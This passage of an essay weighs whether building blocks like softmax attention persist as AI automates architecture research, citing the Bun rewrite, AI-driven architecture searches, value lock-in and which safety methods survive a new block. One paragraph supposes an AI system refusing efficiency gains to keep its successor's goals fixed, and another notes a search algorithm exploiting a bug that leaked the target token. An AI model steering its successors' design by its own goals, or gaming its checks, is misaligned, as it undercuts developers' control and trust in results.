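| AI labour, trials grow with spending | $0.05 billion | $5 billion | $100 billion | 1.05 |

The case for replacement depends heavily on how much computation it takes to establish that a new block works. A gain of less than 1 per cent justifies a switch if trial runs continue to need little computation, but the developer still needs a gain of about 5 per cent if only a large trial can show that the block works at full scale.

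AI labour has already undone an old commitment in one case from ordinary software. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner writes that until very recently, the choice of language was "a one-way decision" for a project like his. Rust would have prevented many of Bun's memory errors, but he estimated that a rewrite would take three engineers a year. In May 2026, about 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude, working in parallel, moved 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

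Sumner works for Anthropic and used one of its unreleased models, so he isn't a neutral source. But Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and found convincing signs that it already contained the Rust version, so the port was good enough for a widely used product.

Using AI to rewrite Bun in Rust saved more time than money. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely compares the AI bill with one engineer's annual base salary at a mid-tier company. Against a baseline of three such salaries, the cost fell by a factor of about three, while the time fell by a factor of 33. Gergely expects similar projects to succeed if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code, a very thorough test suite and a large budget for the model.

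The test suite is the hardest of these to reproduce for a new block. Bun's tests make more than a million checks and don't depend on the language Bun is written in, so the same tests could be run on both versions. Even so, Sumner counts 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

Engineers can test a fast kernel in a similar way, by comparing its output with that of a slow but simple program. AI systems already write useful kernels. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system that has language models repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the versions that score best. The system made a matrix-multiplication kernel used in training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which cut total training time by 1 per cent. It also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by about 32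 per cent.

No reference program exists that could check every answer from a model trained with a new block. MiniMax's hybrids matched full attention on the usual tests before the team found that they were weaker at multi-hop reasoning. AI systems can write more tests, but someone still has to train a model large enough for such a weakness to appear.

Hardware may also get easier to redesign. *ArchAgent* (2026) describes AI agents that design rules for what a processor keeps in its fast internal memory. On recorded Google workloads, the agents improved processor speed by 5.3 per cent over the best earlier rule within two days. On an older single-core test, they needed 18 days for a gain of 0.9 per cent. The researchers estimate that this was three to five times as fast as the human work behind the earlier rules. Shorter design times would help a building block that needs new chips, but manufacturers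 would still have to make the chips.

### AI systems that look for new blocks

AI systems can also search for the challenger architecture. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, had language models propose changes to DeltaNet, a predecessor of Gated DeltaNet, then write the code, run the experiments and analyse the results. The system tried 1,773 designs in models with 20 million parameters, and 1,350 passed the first tests. The team then tried about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and five at 1.3 billion. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $40,000 at $2 an hour.

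The best design averaged 52.01 per cent on 14 tests, compared with 51.04 for DeltaNet and 51.38 for Mamba-2. The gain of about one point over DeltaNet is hard to interpret, because Gated DeltaNet, a later refinement, scored 0.58 points below DeltaNet here. All five new designs also processed training text 18 to 32 per cent more slowly than DeltaNet, and processed prompts at little more than half its speed. If the designs were trained for equal time instead of on equal amounts of text, their advantage might disappear.

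In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter comparison. They gave every design the same training computation and rejected any that took at least 1.2 times as long per training step as the starting point, Gated DeltaNet-2. Sixteen agents, all running on GPT-6 Astra, shared 80 attempts. Each agent had instructions from a different discipline, such as adaptive filtering or dynamical systems, and kept private notes on its own experiments.

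Their best design, Context-First DeltaNet, stores information in a matrix, as Gated DeltaNet-2 does, and adds a vector that contributes the same amount whatever the query. The two together predict the value that belongs to the current key. Suppose the right value is 10, the vector contributes 4 and the matrix contributes 1. The vector moves first, perhaps to 6, and the matrix then has to correct an error of 3 instead of 5. An earlier version updated the matrix first, which improved text prediction but weakened retrieval, and another agent used that result to reverse the order. With 1.3 billion parameters, the results were:

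| Test | Gated DeltaNet-2 | Context-First DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| LAMBADA perplexity (lower is better) | 11.22 | 11.04 |
| Common-sense questions | 52.65% | 54.53% |
| Retrieval from artificial texts | 66.86% | 67.29% |
| Retrieval from real documents | 32.52% | 33.41% |

These improvements on a strong design are real but small. The gain in retrieval from artificial texts fell from 4.0 points at 150 million parameters to 0.4 at 1.3 billion. Liu and colleagues compared the new mixer only with other recurrent mixers, and the agents could not change the feed-forward layers or the depth. The experiment therefore shows that AI systems can refine a known family of mixers, which is a much smaller change than replacing softmax attention.

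Other searches combined existing parts. *Composer* (Acun, 2026) reports hybrids of up to 8 billion parameters that beat Meta's Llama 3.2 by about 2 per cent on average. *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures* (Pepe, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used language-model agents for a similar search. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *AIRA (AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design)*, the best transformer from that search beat Llama 3.2 by 2.4 per cent at 1 billion parameters, and the best hybrid beat it by 3.8 per cent. *Language Modeling by Language Models* (Cheng, Clark and Richardson, 2025) tested more than 1,000 AI-proposed designs of up to 350 million parameters, and the best beat GPT-2 and Mamba-2 on six of nine tests.

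Critics of this method think language models stay too close to what they have read. *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent* (2026) describes their proposals as biased toward a narrow set of familiar patterns. Xu and colleagues found something similar in their own system. They had a language model classify where each design idea came from, and it attributed only 6.6 per cent of the ideas in the 105 best designs to original thinking and nearly half to a library of about 100 human-written papers. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), language models improved a design quickly and then stalled, after which a conventional search algorithm improved it further.

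A search that uses no language model avoids this bias, but it has to explore far more bad designs. In *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations*, Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary algorithm to build networks from operations such as addition, matrix multiplication and softmax. Earlier search methods allowed only variations on known designs, which the researchers suggest is why none discovered self-attention before people did. On a small collection of Shakespeare's plays, the networks found from scratch had a perplexity of 6.11, compared with 6.14 for a GPT-2-style transformer (lower is better). On simple children's stories, their perplexity was 18.36, compared with 9.00 for the transformer.

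All the networks the search algorithm found mixed tokens with some form of attention. This is weak evidence that attention is a natural solution, because the available operations allowed little besides attention and convolution. The algorithm also exploited programming errors that gave a network access to the token it was supposed to predict, until the team added a check. Automated searches need thorough checks as much as Bun's rewrite did, because they are very good at finding ways around weak ones.

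### The speed of AI research today

None of these results amounts to a sustained doubling of research speed, which would mean making two years of progress every year. Raschka reports MiniMax's internal estimate that its M2.7 model handles 30 to 50 per cent of the daily work on its reinforcement-learning experiments. If AI does a share f of the work s times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, the overall speed-up is

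$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

With s = 5, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.3 if the AI does 30 per cent of the work and 1.7 if it does 50 per cent. Even if the AI did its half instantly, the speed-up would be only 2. Reinforcement learning is also only one part of developing a model, and people still define the experiments.

These limits may not last, because a system that qualifies as AGI could presumably do much of the remaining human work and have better ideas than today's models. But training runs would still take time and computation, so a laboratory with a million AI researchers might have to choose carefully which of their ideas to test. It would probably replace building blocks more often than laboratories do today, though much less often than its supply of ideas would allow.

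### Reasons to keep the existing blocks

AI labour can improve the incumbent too. AlphaEvolve's faster FlashAttention kernel made softmax attention harder to beat, and M2.7 helped to develop a family of models that uses full attention in every layer. If AI makes both blocks more efficient by the same factor, the challenger's advantage g stays the same, so this argument supports persistence only if the incumbent improves more. The challenger should usually improve more, because engineers have already made many of the easy improvements to attention. A recurrent mixer with immature kernels has more room for improvement, so cheap AI labour should narrow the tuning gap.

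Language models have been trained on much more text about popular designs than about rare ones, so they may be better at improving the popular ones, which could help existing designs persist. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), researchers gave an agent an image model that applied attention across channels, the separate features of an image, instead of across positions. They expected some of the agent's intuitions to be wrong because it had seen the usual form many times more often. AI assistants could therefore create a new kind of increasing returns, in which the more popular a block is, the better AI can improve it. Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, similarly expects new path dependencies as AI takes over software production. But a system that can run its own experiments can also learn about a rare design,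 so this advantage should shrink as AI improves.

An AI system might also be reluctant to adopt a new block, even when switching takes no engineering work, because the change makes its successor's behaviour harder to predict. If it wants the successor to pursue the same goals, it faces the problem that human developers face now. Suppose a new block adds a 1 per cent chance that the successor will pursue different goals, and the system considers that outcome as bad as losing $1 trillion. It should then reject any efficiency gain worth less than about $10 billion. But the same argument applies to new training data and larger models, and a capable system may be better than people at testing its successors.

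Leventov points out that modular systems give developers a further reason to standardise. What they need to standardise depends on how the modules communicate. Modules that exchange text need no common block, but if modules exchange activations or KV caches, the size and meaning of those numbers must match across modules, so changing one module may require changing all the others. A stable interface can also make parts easier to replace. Liu and colleagues could test 63 different mixers quickly because each fitted into the same residual stack. In such cases, the interface is more likely to become locked in than the parts that connect to it.

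### Preserving a design on purpose

Developers could also preserve a design because they want it to last. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would let an institution preserve detailed values and pursue them for millions of years or longer. A human institution's values drift because its members die, change their minds or lose power. An AGI's weights are a file, so an institution could store many copies and compare them to correct errors. If each of three copies of a bit has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that a majority is wrong is about three in a trillion.

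The institution could also restart a stored AGI to check whether a decision matched the original values. To keep control, it would still have to withstand disasters, rebellion and outside rivals. Finnveden and colleagues think an institution with overwhelming economic and military power could do this, but they do not predict that any institution will.

Preserving values does not require keeping the same blocks in general use. An institution whose founding AGI is a transformer could keep that model as a judge and give nearly all the work to models built from better blocks. Softmax attention would then survive as long as the institution did, but might account for less than a thousandth of its computation. The blocks would persist in a sense, but by lock-in Leventov means that the first AGI's blocks remain the standard ones.

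The link between values and blocks gets stronger if nobody can reliably transfer values from one architecture to another. The institution might then ban new blocks for important tasks, because a more efficient model with slightly different goals would defeat the institution's purpose. A dominant institution could maintain the ban even at g = 10. Such a ban would be very expensive for competing developers unless they could agree on it and check one another. Deliberate preservation of blocks is therefore most plausible when there is little competition and methods for aligning new designs are poor.

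### Consequences for safety research

Leventov uses his conjectures to judge which safety research is worth doing. His example is self-other overlap, a method that trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways. He thinks trying to build this tendency into a combination of transformer and state-space blocks could have a relatively high impact, because those blocks will probably still be in use. Someone who expects a complete overhaul of the architecture would value the project much less.

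The training method itself hardly depends on the block, however. Researchers can show the model two matched texts, one about itself and one about someone else, and penalise the difference between the resulting activations h:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \lVert h_{\text{self}} - h_{\text{other}} \rVert^2$$

Any network with comparable activations will do. Leventov's idea of using a state-space block to support the overlap does depend on that block, but the basic method would survive its replacement. Other safety methods vary in the same way:

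| Method | What it requires | Would it survive a new mixer? |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural tests and red-teaming | Inputs and outputs | Yes |
| Training on human preferences | Outputs and a way to train the model | Yes |
| Self-other overlap, probes and steering | Comparable activations | Probably, after new fitting |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Important reasoning in readable text | Only if the reasoning stays readable |
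| Analysis of attention heads | Attention weights | Only in remaining attention layers |

Training on human preferences has already survived one change of block. Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced its modern form in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), in the same month that Vaswani and colleagues published the transformer. They trained networks without transformer blocks to play Atari games and control simulated robots. People compared pairs of short clips, and a reward model learned to predict their choices:

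$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the total rewards that the model assigns to the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, it predicts that a person will choose the first clip 73 per cent of the time. The formula does not refer to any layer type, and OpenAI later used the same approach to train transformer language models to follow instructions. A method can still work less well on a new block, and the behavioural tests would have to be good enough to detect this.

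Paul Christiano had already made the wider case for such research in his 2016 essay *Prosaic AI Alignment*. He defined prosaic AGI as AGI built without qualitatively new ideas about how intelligence works, and argued that safety researchers should prepare for it. His essay predates the transformer, so a prosaic approach would still apply if the transformer block were replaced, as long as developers kept training large networks in broadly familiar ways.

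Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects a larger change. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he describes a system in which one part learns a model of the world from scratch and another, largely built in, supplies the system's drives, roughly as the hypothalamus and brainstem do in people. Such a system would keep learning as it acted. Its goals would come mainly from rewards, whereas a language model first learns by imitating human text. A developer could in principle build the learning part from transformer blocks, but monitoring the system's written reasoning might still fail because it might never learn to reason in human language. Christiano's approach and Byrnes's expectation therefore differ mostly over training, and a prediction that softmax attention will persist does little to settle that disagreement.

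For much of today's safety research, whether a building block lasts until the first AGI matters more than whether it lasts beyond that point. If the first AGI contains softmax attention, methods for understanding attention could help make that system safe, even if it replaces attention with something else a year later. Those methods could also matter long afterwards, because people may rely on the first AGI to design and test its successors.

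A researcher can compare a specialised project with a general one by estimating the probability p that the systems that matter will use the block. If the specialised project is worth V when they use it and nothing when they don't, and the general project is worth W in either case, the specialised project is better when pV > W. At p = 0.9, V has to be about 11 per cent larger than W, but at p = 0.3 it has to be more than three times as large. Someone who shares Byrnes's expectation should use a low p for work on attention heads, and should also doubt that general methods would keep their full value if they assume a model trained on human text.
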